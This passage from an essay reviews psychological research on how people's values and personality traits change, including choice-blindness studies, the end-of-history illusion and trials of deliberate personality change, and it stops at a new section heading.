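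Some life transitions change people's values less than one might expect, because the people who choose them already have suitable values. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, studied new police recruits, students of business and psychology, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values fitted the new setting near the start. Further adjustment was clearest among the migrants, who had changed their work, home, friends and language at once. A recruit who values independence can still pursue it at weekends, but a migrant keeps less of her old life. People may therefore keep their values stable by choosing places that suit them, without thinking of this as protecting their values.

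### How a change gets started

Bardi and Goodwin, who distinguish automatic from effortful routes to value change, also describe five processes that can start a change. A new lawyer could experience all five at her firm. Talk of bonuses and rankings can keep bringing status to mind (priming), which affects her values mainly without her awareness. She may also adjust to what the firm rewards (adaptation) or model herself on a partner she admires (identification), with or without noticing. She is usually aware of the other two processes. A colleague may argue her into a different view of what matters (persuasion), or she may bring her values into line with her words after telling recruiter after recruiter that she loves commercial litigation (consistency maintenance).

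On this model, a single reminder has only a temporary effect. It takes repetition or conscious reconsideration to build up a new way of seeing things that can compete with the old one. The Finnish students' concern for security fits this model, since it rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level.

Experimenters have tried to produce such changes on purpose. Russo, Danioni and colleagues reviewed 25 of these experiments in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (2022). Nearly all reported some effect, usually small to medium. In one, students ranked their values and then saw an invented ranking that they were told came from their peers. They read an essay praising the top-ranked value and wrote about why their peers might prize it. That value became more important to them, and the opposite values became less so. In other experiments,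 people thought about their own death, watched scenes from a film, or remembered a parent comforting them. The largest effect came from a study in which four people spent 180 days shut in a simulated spacecraft. They cared less about power afterwards, but the study is weak evidence because it was so small and had no comparison group.

Only two of the 25 experiments checked whether the change lasted beyond the short term. In the first, by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling times when they had helped someone, and writing an essay to persuade others that kindness is important. The effect was still there four weeks later in a sample of 58. In the second, participants imagined how they would feel if they fully lived up to each of their values. Their ratings rose at once, but three months later only protecting the environment,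 social justice and social order were still rated higher.

These results are weak evidence of how easily someone could lose a value she cares about. Most participants were undergraduates, journals tend not to publish failures, and a student who has just written an essay praising kindness may feel she ought to rate it highly. Most of the experiments also promoted concern for others, and few people would mind having more of that. Although Russo and colleagues call the changes "voluntary", the experimenters picked the values. The participants had not asked to change, so we can learn little from their scores about whether they would have welcomed or refused it.

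A few of the experiments looked at how people defend their values. Students read an attack on equality, and those who had first written arguments for or against equality rated it as more important afterwards than those who had not. People can apparently protect a value by thinking about it beforehand, if they know an attack is coming.

### Misremembering one's earlier views

People often don't notice their views changing, and they may not realise it afterwards either. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked American high-school students for their opinions on a range of issues, including busing pupils to achieve racial integration. Some days later, the students discussed busing in small groups. In each group, a well-prepared student working for the experimenters argued against the others' position, and many of them shifted towards his.

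Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that the researchers would check. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered accurately. Those who had been persuaded remembered an earlier opinion much like their new one, and the students who had favoured busing recalled, on average, that they had been against it. They did not report that the discussion had changed their minds.

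*Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (Gregory Markus, 1986) used a survey of Americans who had finished high school in 1965, and of their parents. In 1982, interviewers asked them what they had thought in 1973 about matters such as women's role in society and the rights of people accused of crimes. On most of the specific issues, their recollections were closer to their current opinions than to what they had said in 1973. People seem to work out what they used to think partly from what they think now, assuming they haven't changed much.

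### Defending an answer one never gave

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested self-knowledge over a few minutes instead of nine years. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they gave 160 volunteers a two-page survey on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with moral statements. As the volunteers turned the pages, a hidden slip of paper replaced two of the statements with their opposites. For instance, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the volunteers to read out some of their answers and explain them.

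Sixty-nine per cent of the volunteers accepted at least one of the two reversed answers as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Researchers call this choice blindness. Some volunteers may have noticed and kept quiet, or thought they had misread the sentence the first time. That could explain why they didn't object, but it is a weaker explanation for why they argued for the opposite position.

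Secretly reversing people's answers can also change their later opinions. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on prominent political issues. The participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and those who had been asked to give reasons for the false answers had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking caught more of the reversals, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

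A Swedish experiment altered people's answers before an election and found that their voting intentions shifted too. Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, later tried something similar in Argentina and found no such shift. Their participants accepted many of the false answers, but with less confidence than they had in their real ones, so they may have partly registered the discrepancy.

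All of these studies concern opinions on particular issues, and people may keep better track of whether they care about honesty than of where they once stood on busing. Even so, the studies suggest that guarding one's values is harder than refusing Gandhi's pill. Gandhi knows what the pill will do and when he would be taking it. The German activists' regard for conservation grew by about 0.03 points a year on a nine-point scale, too slowly for anyone to feel. An activist who wondered at 46 whether she had changed would have had to rely on memories that her present views had probably coloured. To guard her earlier values, she would have needed outside evidence, such as a letter she wrote at 28 or a friend who remembered what she used to say.

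So the fact that she did nothing to stop the change doesn't show that she accepted it. Arguing hard for a value is also poor evidence that someone is protecting the values they started with. Many of the volunteers in Sweden argued just as readily for positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. The partner who once wanted to work for immigrants may sincerely defend the firm's priorities and believe that she has always held them.

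## Do people expect their values to change?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) concluded in *The End of History Illusion* that people generally underestimate how much their values will change. Participants aged 18 to 68 tended to think they had changed a lot over the past ten years and would change much less over the next ten. The researchers called this an illusion because people seem to fall for it at every age. A typical 30-year-old thinks she has mostly finished changing, and so does a typical 40-year-old, who can remember how different she was at 30.

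Later work supports only part of this famous finding. People probably underestimate how much they will change, but some of the gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found comes from how they measured it.

### Matching forecasts with memories

Most of the participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four-fifths were women. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality test. The researchers then asked a random group to fill it in again as they would have done ten years earlier, and the rest to answer as they expected to in ten years. Each person's change score was the average distance between the two sets of answers, regardless of direction.

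Quoidbach and colleagues compared each group's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. The 18-year-olds predicted how much they would change by 28, and the 28-year-olds recalled how much they had changed since 18. Comparing the forecasts and memories of people of the same age would have been unfair because people change less as they get older. A 28-year-old may be right to expect less change in the next decade than in her last. Across 41 pairings of adjacent age groups, the forecasters expected less change than the older people remembered.

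Another 2,717 people did the same with ten of Schwartz's values. The gap between forecasts and memories was larger than for personality, with a standardised effect of 0.46 against 0.14. It shrank with age but was still present in people over 50.

People may not remember how much they valued honesty ten years ago, but they probably remember who their best friend was. The researchers therefore asked 7,130 people about their best friend and favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some said whether each was the same as ten years earlier, and others predicted whether it would be the same in ten years. Again, people predicted fewer changes than people ten years older reported.

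In the final experiment, some of the 170 participants named their favourite band and said how much they would pay now to see it perform in ten years. Their average answer was $129. The others named the band they had liked best ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. Their average answer was $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future pleasures because they assume their tastes will last. But nobody bought a ticket, and people may offer less for an old favourite partly because the band is past its best.

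### Are the memories accurate?

The forecasters may have been right if the older people exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers relied on people's memories when data on actual change would have been more convincing.

Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from a large American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. The Americans took a different test from the French participants, so the researchers could not compare the scores directly. They calculated how closely each group's two sets of scores agreed, on a measure where 1 means no change. Agreement was 0.52 for the Americans' actual scores, 0.51 for the French participants' present and remembered scores, and 0.65 for their present and predicted scores. People therefore seemed to remember about the right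 amount of change but predict too little.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. *The Geometry of Belief Change* (Epstein, 2025) points out that errors from two rounds of a survey can add up and make people seem to change more than they did. This affects the Americans, who took their two tests years apart, more than the French participants, who gave both sets of answers in one sitting. If the French participants still reported as much change as the American tests showed, they may have overestimated how much they had changed.

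The researchers did not make this comparison for values. People tend to make the opposite error with attitudes, remembering too little change. If the same is true of values, people's forecasts were even further off than the study suggests.

### Why a best guess can hide expected change

Suppose a law student rates the importance of wealth at 4 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or 6. If a researcher asks her to predict her future rating as a single number, she can sensibly answer 4. The researcher then records a predicted change of zero, although the student expects her rating to move two points.

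Let *c* be her present rating and *F* her uncertain future one. The researcher measures |E(*F*) − *c*|, the distance between her present rating and her best guess of the future one. The amount of change she expects is E|*F* − *c*|, the average distance between her present rating and her possible future ones. The first quantity is never larger than the second, and it is smaller whenever she thinks her rating could go either up or down.

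People ten years older know whether their ratings rose or fell. If half rose by two points and half fell by two, they will remember an average change of two points, ignoring direction. Younger people who knew these odds would still predict an average change of zero, so the study would find an illusion that didn't exist.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised this objection soon after the paper came out. A blog post for psychologists, *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), supports his objection. It also reports that readers of his blog reanalysed the raw data and found that the effect largely disappeared, but only some of the data sets allowed this check.

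The study of friends and favourites has a similar problem. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that he will have a new best friend in ten years should answer "the same", because that is more likely. If everyone reasons this way and 40% do change best friends, the forecasts will contain no changes at all. Participants had chosen from four answers, ranging from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", but the researchers later reduced these to two for clarity. The effect was 0.19 with two answers and only 0.06 with all four, as we would expect if many forecasters thought a change was possible but not likely.

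Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a follow-up study, they asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction can answer this question accurately. People predicting their future still expected less change than people ten years older reported. This is the best evidence in the paper that the illusion is real, but it isn't conclusive. Some people may have answered by picturing their most likely future self, who would be much like their present one. The question also covered the whole person, not just values.

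### Asking directly about values

In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students directly how much their values had changed over the past ten years and would change over the next ten. On a scale from 1 to 7, British students rated past change at 5.10 and future change at 3.83. Students in Macau, China, rated the two almost equally, at 4.68 and 4.67.

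The British figures alone do not show an illusion. These students were 22 on average, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about 12, and they may have been right to expect less change by 32. Guo and Spina partly addressed this by asking a smaller group about one year in each direction. The British students still thought they had changed more as people in the past year than they would in the next, and the Chinese students still saw no difference.

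Guo and Spina also had the students rate ten values for the present and for ten years earlier or later. British and Chinese students predicted nearly the same amount of change, 1.09 and 1.10 points per value. But the British recalled more past change, 1.61 points compared with 1.18 for the Chinese. The British also felt that their past selves were further away, which partly explained why they thought they had changed more. Guo and Spina suggest that Westerners may exaggerate their past change, whether or not they also underestimate their future change.

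Some people who expect little change may also be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect either trait to change over the next ten. Their forecast roughly matches what happens to most people at those ages.

### Average change and individual change

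Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording people's forecasts and waiting. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, describe doing this with 2,390 Americans from the same long-running survey. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years, and the survey asked them again nine years later. Younger adults were too hopeful, with 56% ending up less satisfied than they had predicted and only 15% more satisfied. Older adults tended to be too gloomy. Busseri and Harris had concluded in 2019 that most people either predicted their satisfaction accurately or expected too much change.

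In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that their critics had looked at change in the group's average (mean-level change) and missed how much each person changed. To adapt their example, suppose three people all rate their lives at 5 and predict a 6. Ten years later, one is at 9 and the other two are at 3. The average is still 5, so as a group they expected too much change. But each person predicted a change of one point and changed by at least two, so individually they expected too little.

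Busseri and Harris replied that they had looked at individuals too. In their view, the disagreement was over whether to count the direction of change or only its size. When they ignored direction, they also found that people changed more than predicted, by an average of 0.97 points instead of 0.82. But 38% of people had predicted the size of their change correctly, while 36% had expected too little change and 26% too much.

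Both sides are therefore right about the numbers. People underestimated the size of their change by about 15% on average, but most individuals did not underestimate it at all. Even the 15% may be too high, because noise in the ratings would exaggerate how far people moved. Ellenberg's objection also applies, since participants gave a single best guess. Life satisfaction is also not a value, and a widower's satisfaction may fall by four points while he still cares about the same things.

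### Overlooking change for the worse

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) compared people's forecasts of their own values with the values they later reported. They surveyed 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and another 203 students in the months before and after graduation. Both times, the students rated their traits and the importance of ten values. In the first survey they also predicted their later answers, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones.

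On average, the students expected to change less than they did. They also remembered less change than had taken place, which casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that people's memories are accurate. Their forecasts differed from their memories by 0.18 standard deviations and from their actual change by 0.72. The 2013 study of values measured only the first of these gaps. However, the students did not show this pattern on the most reliable of the personality tests, which counts against a general illusion and means that noise may account for some of the apparent change on the others.

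Molouki and colleagues also compared the direction of predicted and actual changes. They counted a rise in score as an improvement and a fall as a decline, because another group of 100 people had said they would be pleased to score higher, and displeased to score lower, on each of the five traits and on nine of the ten values (all but conformity). On most of the measures, about half of the students improved and half declined, but far fewer had predicted a decline, and those who did had expected a smaller one.

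In the year-long study, for example, the students whose personality scores fell dropped by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale, though they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those who improved rose by 13 points, having predicted a rise of nearly 8. The first group's predictions were less accurate partly because of arithmetic: if nearly everyone expects to improve and half get worse, that half will be further off even if they judged their prospects just as carefully. On the whole, though, the students expected to change for the better and overlooked the chance that they might get worse.

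A decline in values is harder to interpret. A student who rates all ten values one point lower has the same priorities as before, and some people would be glad to care less about power. In the second study, Molouki and colleagues let the students decide which changes were improvements, and the overall pattern was the same.

The British participants in Foad and colleagues' research were also optimistic. In the first three of the four studies, students expected to care more about other people's welfare, their own success and new experiences. Concern for others and personal success are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, but the students seemed to think they could have more of both. In the fourth study, which surveyed 520 members of the public, some older participants appeared more aware of the conflict.

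The students expected wealth, influence and success to become more important relative to their other values. But in the German panels, people came to care less about such things between their twenties and their forties. If British students develop in a similar way, they are right to expect their values to change but wrong about the direction. The questions also affected the ratings. Students who rated their past, present and future values gave present openness to change an average of 5.02, while those who rated only their present values gave it 4.03. That one-point difference is about as large as the change Guo and Spina's students predicted over ten years.

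### Why people might expect too little change

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two explanations for the illusion. People may find it hard to imagine specific changes in themselves and so assume such changes are unlikely. They may also be reluctant to consider becoming different because they think well of their present values and like to believe they know themselves. This second explanation would make the illusion a little like guarding one's values, although people would be protecting their good opinion of themselves rather than the values.

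The evidence is mixed on whether self-regard helps explain the gap between remembered and expected change. The gap is larger among Americans than among Japanese people, and Americans with higher self-esteem show a somewhat larger gap for life satisfaction. But Guo and Spina found that how favourably their students compared themselves with others did not explain the difference between the British and the Chinese.

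A third possibility is that people think personality is fixed in everyone. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the answers with data on 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans underestimated how much all five major personality traits change relative to other characteristics, such as health and income. Since they were judging the average person, vanity is unlikely to fully explain the error. Wright and colleagues did not ask about Schwartz's values, so people may be better at judging how much those change.

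### Forecasts, hopes and promises

People probably foresee some of the change in their values, and they are worst at foreseeing changes they would dislike. This conclusion is tentative because Molouki and colleagues compared forecasts of values with later ratings over a year at most, and only in young adults. The label "end of history" is also an exaggeration, since the British students expected a moderate amount of change in their values (3.83 on a seven-point scale).

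None of these researchers asked people whether they would try to prevent a change, so a man who predicts that his church will matter just as much to him at 60 may never have considered losing his faith, or may be terrified of losing it. Molouki's students had little reason to guard their values, since they mostly expected changes they would like. They might have felt differently about the declines they failed to predict.

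A forecast about one's own values can also be partly a promise. A bride who says she will still love her husband in ten years may know the divorce rate, but she is telling him what she intends to do. Foad and colleagues found that people's ratings of their future values helped predict how they intended to behave, even after accounting for their present values. So when the law student predicts that she will care just as much about her clients in ten years, she may be failing to imagine that she could change, or resolving to stay the same.

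The concert experiment came closest to measuring what people would do about a change, but it doesn't show them resisting one. Participants who offered $129 to see their favourite band in ten years presumably assumed they would still like it. They would have been guarding their taste in music if they had expected it to change and paid to prevent that.

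## How many people want to change their personality, and do they succeed?

Psychologists who study which changes people want have mostly asked about traits, not values. They usually ask about the "Big Five": extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and cooperation), conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), emotional stability (calmness, the opposite of neuroticism) and openness to experience. If a shy man wants to be more outgoing, works at it and succeeds, they call this volitional personality change.

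### Wishes, goals and efforts

Most people say they want to change when a survey asks about one trait at a time. Hudson and Fraley (2016), in *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?*, surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70. At every age, at least 78% wanted to increase each of the Big Five traits, although older people wanted slightly smaller increases. An American survey from 2014 gave higher figures, between 87% and 97% depending on the trait.

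Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021), in *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?*, asked 13,278 college students in 55 countries and Hong Kong whether they were currently trying to change their personality, and 60% said yes. Those who said yes then described their aim in their own words. They most often wanted more emotional stability (30%), followed by conscientiousness (20%), extraversion (16%) and agreeableness (14%).

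Baranski and colleagues suspect that rating scales exaggerate people's goals, because most people will readily agree that they would like to be kinder or better organised. To answer yes to the researchers' own question, students had to believe they were already working on something, and they then had to say what it was.

The share of students who were trying to change their personality ranged from 21% in Kenya to 82% in Thailand. Language may account for some of that difference. The survey used 42 languages, and "trying to change your personality" could sound like ordinary self-improvement in one and like admitting a serious fault in another. College students are also a more select group in some countries than in others.

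The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a master's thesis, *Exploring Characteristics and Predictors Associated With Lack of Desire for Volitional Personality Change*. Ackerman (2025) asked the same 1,102 Michigan State University students several versions of the question. She asked about desires and goals, defining goals as intentions to attempt a change. She also asked about personality in general and each of the Big Five traits.

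| What the students were asked about | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| A desire to change their personality | 37% | 46% |
| A goal of changing their personality | 29% | 54% |
| A desire to change on each trait | 90% for at least one | 4% for all five |
| A goal of changing on each trait | 76% for at least one | 12% for all five |

The remaining students gave neutral answers. A researcher could therefore report from this sample that 29% of students seek to change their personality, or that 90% do. At least three-quarters of the students who said they did not want to change their personality must also have said they wanted to change on some trait.

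These students may not have been confused, because "personality" can suggest everything that makes someone who she is, while Ackerman described extraversion with words such as "energetic" and "talkative". A law student can want to speak up more in seminars without wanting to be a different person. Wright and colleagues, who found that Americans underestimate how much traits change, suggest that people may not count self-improvement as change because they think of it as uncovering someone they were always capable of being.

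Goals were less common than desires, and about a fifth of the students who wanted to change their personality had no goal of doing so. People may be less keen still when changing takes up their time. For *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) advertised an eight-week course in Heidelberg on handling stress and getting on with others. Of the 561 people who looked into it and passed the screening, 64% did not enrol. The course cost 80 euros, which participants could more than earn back by attending and filling in questionnaires, but it also required eight two-hour sessions. Many of those who did not enrol may have wanted to change, but not enough to take the course.

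### Why some people want to stay as they are

Ackerman gave the students who did not want to change their personality a list of possible reasons and let them tick as many as they liked. About 82% said they were content with their personality even if it was not perfect, and the same share said it made them unique. Seventy-three percent said their personality had got them where they were, and 41% said it was already ideal. Only 13% thought change was impossible, and 12% thought it was too difficult.

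A third of these students were worried that a different personality would bring unwanted changes in other parts of their lives. This worry comes closest to guarding, because these students foresaw a loss and wanted to avoid it. Contentment is weaker evidence, because people who are happy with their personality may not seek change but wouldn't necessarily resist it.

On one test of narcissism, students' overall scores were unrelated to wanting to change, and on another, the more narcissistic students wanted to change slightly more. Ackerman had expected narcissists to see no need to change, but apparently some want to because they are insecure and easily hurt. Students who wanted no change tended to have higher self-esteem and be more satisfied with their lives.

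### Wanting to change and working at it

*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments. People who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to report having more of it by the end, and behaving accordingly. Hudson and Fraley also tried to help some participants, chosen at random, by having them set weekly goals. One version of this help made no difference. In the other, participants learned to make "if-then" plans, which tie a specific action to a specific occasion, and changed more than the control group.

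The first result doesn't show that wanting a change causes it. People who are low on a trait tend to want more of it, and some of them will have scored low because they took the test during a bad week. Their later scores would rise even if they did nothing. The comparison between randomly chosen groups avoids this problem, but only one of the two interventions worked.

In *You Have to Follow Through* (2018), Hudson, Briley and colleagues tried to separate the effect of wanting to change from the effect of acting on it. They asked 377 students on personality psychology courses at two American universities which traits they wanted to work on. Each week for 15 weeks, the students could accept small, concrete "challenges" from a list of 50 for each trait, and the following week they reported how often they had completed them. Someone who wanted to be more extraverted might start by thinking up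 questions to ask people, then say hello to a stranger, and later introduce herself and ask two of her questions. People can't simply stop feeling angry when told to, so the challenges for emotional stability were mostly things that help indirectly, such as exercise.

Students who completed more challenges changed more, but those who only accepted more did not. This fits a theory of how traits develop, in which people who keep acting in a certain way eventually do it out of habit and come to see themselves differently. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to complete the challenges. A student who managed to introduce herself to strangers may have been having an easier term, or may already have been growing more confident. Participation also fell from 365 students in the second week to 115 in the last.

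Wanting to change seems to help a little. In *A systematic review of volitional personality change research*, Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) used a 2020 analysis that pooled a dozen of these studies to estimate how much people change without a formal programme. People whose wish to change is well above average changed by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations in three months, compared with about 0.04 for people of a similar age in general. According to the calculation in the review's supplement, participants with an average wish to change also showed more than half of that 0.14, and the stronger wish added about 0.06.

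Teenagers may find it harder to change deliberately. Bleckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Change in Adolescence*, had 245 Germans with an average age of nearly 16 reflect on their personalities and choose what they most wanted to change. Most wanted to be more confident, sociable or composed, usually at school. They reported on their efforts for 14 days and on their traits over two months, and few of the traits changed significantly. Teenagers who were confident and composed at the start were more likely to feel they were succeeding.

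### A coach on the phone

*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest trial, which tested PEACH, a smartphone app whose chatbot talks to users daily for three months. The chatbot makes users aware of the gap between how they are and how they want to be, encourages them to reflect on their assumptions, and sets them small tasks outside their comfort zone. The 1,523 people enrolled chose which trait to change and in which direction. Those randomly assigned to wait a month before starting changed less during that month than those already using the app.

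Over the three months, people who wanted more of a trait reported a rise of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less of one reported a fall of 0.58. A rise of 0.52 would take an average person past about 70% of the original group. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed a change in those who wanted to increase a trait (0.35), but reported a smaller change, which was not statistically significant, in those who wanted to decrease one (0.22). The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

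These results are impressive for an app, but the evidence for them is weaker than the trial's size suggests. Only 552 of the 1,523 participants completed the test at the end of the three months (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022, *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*). Those who felt they weren't making progress may have been the most likely to drop out. The waiting group also got the app after a month, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison when they measured the larger changes.

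Olaru and colleagues also looked at which parts of a trait had changed. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but not more assertive or energetic. Those who wanted to be more conscientious reported becoming moderately more productive and organised. Perhaps the app is better at changing specific behaviours, such as seeing friends or tidying a desk, than at changing a whole trait. This analysis covered the three most popular goals separately, and the changes that friends and relatives reported were small and not significant.

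### The average effect

Haehner and colleagues combined the results of seven intervention studies, including the PEACH trial. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, from before to after each programme, with the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

| Trait | Average change | 95% interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 | 3 |
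| Emotional stability | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 8 |
| Openness | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.88 | 5 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.52 | 6 |
| All traits | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 26 |

The interval for the overall effect only just excludes zero, and the intervals for three of the five traits include zero. One of the three is emotional stability, the trait that students around the world most often said they were trying to improve. The average effect of 0.22 is also not much larger than the 0.14 that the same reviewers estimated for people who strongly wanted to change but were not in a programme. The studies varied too much in length and method for an exact comparison, but programmes may add less than their before-and-after figures suggest.

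At follow-up the average was higher, at 0.37 (0.14 to 0.59). But only some studies had a follow-up, and their effects were already larger when the programmes ended, averaging 0.31, so the higher average doesn't show that people kept improving afterwards. There is also no sign here that the gains disappear within a few months.

Psychotherapy provides some evidence that people can change their personality. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* covers 207 studies, mostly of clinical treatments, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. Patients mainly became less neurotic. Most presumably wanted relief from depression or anxiety rather than a new personality, so the review is better evidence that traits can change than that people can change them at will.

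### Have they changed, or only their answers?

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. Someone who has spent three months trying to be more sociable knows which answer would count as success. She may give it to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect, or to convince herself that the effort was worthwhile.

In *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood*, a single brief exercise in behaving differently changed how people rated their own traits, even ones that are normally quite stable. One exercise is unlikely to have changed their personalities, so a higher score after a three-month programme may partly reflect recent behaviour.

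To check whether general enthusiasm had inflated people's ratings of themselves, Olaru and colleagues compared people working on one trait with people using the same app to work on another. Both groups had put in effort and hoped for results, so general enthusiasm alone would have produced similar ratings in both. This is only a partial check, because a person trying to become more sociable has a special reason to notice, or imagine, improvement in that trait. Friends' ratings are better evidence, although the participants recruited these friends themselves, and many of the friends probably knew about the attempt.

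The Heidelberg course included a test that is harder to fake than a questionnaire. The 165 participants, aged 19 to 78, sorted words as quickly as possible. Some words referred to themselves or others, and some described a trait, such as "calm" or "talkative". People who associate themselves with calmness should be faster when the task pairs "me" with "calm". On the questionnaires, participants' emotional stability rose from about 2.9 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, and their extraversion rose slightly. On the speed test, they came to associate themselves more with extraversion but no more with calmness, although they had reported the most improvement in emotional stability.

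Küchler and colleagues think that automatic associations may take longer to change. Some psychologists question how reliable such tests are, so this result doesn't prove that the participants were no calmer. A year later, the 100 people who still responded reported about as much emotional stability as at the end of the course, but much of the small gain in extraversion had disappeared. Older and younger participants changed by similar amounts. The article did not compare any of these changes with those of people on the waiting list. The team made that comparison in a separate publication on the course's effects.

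A waiting list is a weak control because people on it know they are not getting help yet and may put off trying to change until they do. In *Volitional Personality Development*, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026) call for trials that give the control group some other activity, follow participants for longer, and measure behaviour as well as collecting ratings from participants and people who know them. They also warn that programmes could put pressure on people to conform. That would matter when judging whether people welcome change, since a quiet employee who signs up for an extraversion course because of her manager has not really sought to change.

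On current evidence, people who work at changing their personality can probably change some traits a little and keep most of the gain for at least several months. *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, a 2024 review, likewise describes small changes as possible and a completely different personality as difficult to achieve.

### Is wanting to be calmer wanting new values?

Suppose a legal-aid lawyer gets so anxious in court that she forgets her arguments. To become calmer, she takes up running and practises speaking in front of friends. She is trying to change a lasting pattern of feeling, but she is doing it to get her clients a fair hearing, which she has cared about all along. Someone determined never to change her values could do the same. So could the kind of agent Bostrom describes, which protects its final goals and improves its means of achieving them.

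Like this lawyer, most people who want to change a trait seem to want to do so to achieve something else, such as better relationships, according to the book chapter *Volitional personality change*. The German teenagers, for example, wanted to make friends. Michigan State students who wanted to change their personality most often hoped to become more confident (80%), and 72% wanted to be happier. Only 20% ticked dissatisfaction with their personality or traits as a reason.

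Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults how much they wanted to change each of 24 "character strengths", such as kindness, creativity and perseverance. On average, people wanted more of all 24. They most wanted to increase the strengths most closely linked to well-being, but a strength's moral value did not predict how much they wanted to change it. About a third of the German speakers went on to a training programme built around the strengths they most wanted to change.

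Some people want a trait for its own sake. A man may want to be kinder because he thinks kindness is good, whether or not it wins him friends. But he already values kindness and wants his behaviour to match. In Frankfurt's terms, he has a higher-order desire to be moved by other people's needs more often than he is. If he succeeded, he might come to rate kindness as more important, a modest change in his values that he would endorse by his present ones. Spirituality may be similar. Gander and Wagner found that for most strengths, people wanted more of what they lacked, but those who were already spiritual were the keenest to become more so.

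People can also close the gap between how they are and how they would like to be by accepting themselves as they are. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, contrast this self-acceptance with self-improvement. A shy woman, for example, might stop wishing she were outgoing. Her ideal would change while her shyness stayed the same, which is closer to a change in values than anything the lawyer wants. It may not be a change in values, though, if she only ever wanted to be outgoing because she thought people would like her better.

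Changing a trait could still unintentionally affect a person's values. The lawyer may be anxious partly because she cares so much about whether her clients win, and she might care less once she is calm. The trials measured whether people became calmer or more sociable, so they can't show how often this happens or whether people would mind. Researchers could ask participants at the start whether they would still want to be calmer if it made them care less about the people who depend on them. The lawyer would probably say no, even though she is working hard to change her personality.

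## Are people less willing to change their moral traits?

Most people seem to want to be calmer more than they want to be more honest or compassionate. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) asked 800 students to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, on a scale from −2 (much less of the trait) to 2 (much more). Another 958 people who knew the students well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in the students' honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

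In *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority* (Reynolds, 2020), students picked their top three goals from a list of 21. In one of the two samples, 48% picked becoming less anxious and 44% becoming less depressed, while only 9% picked becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general. These choices measure priorities, so a student who didn't pick honesty may still have liked the idea of being more honest.

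Friends and relatives had similar priorities, even though they would presumably benefit if the student became kinder or more truthful. They may have seen little to improve, since they rated the students' morals at about 4.5 on a five-point scale, while the students rated their own at 4.0. The students had also chosen their raters.

### Do people think they are good enough already?

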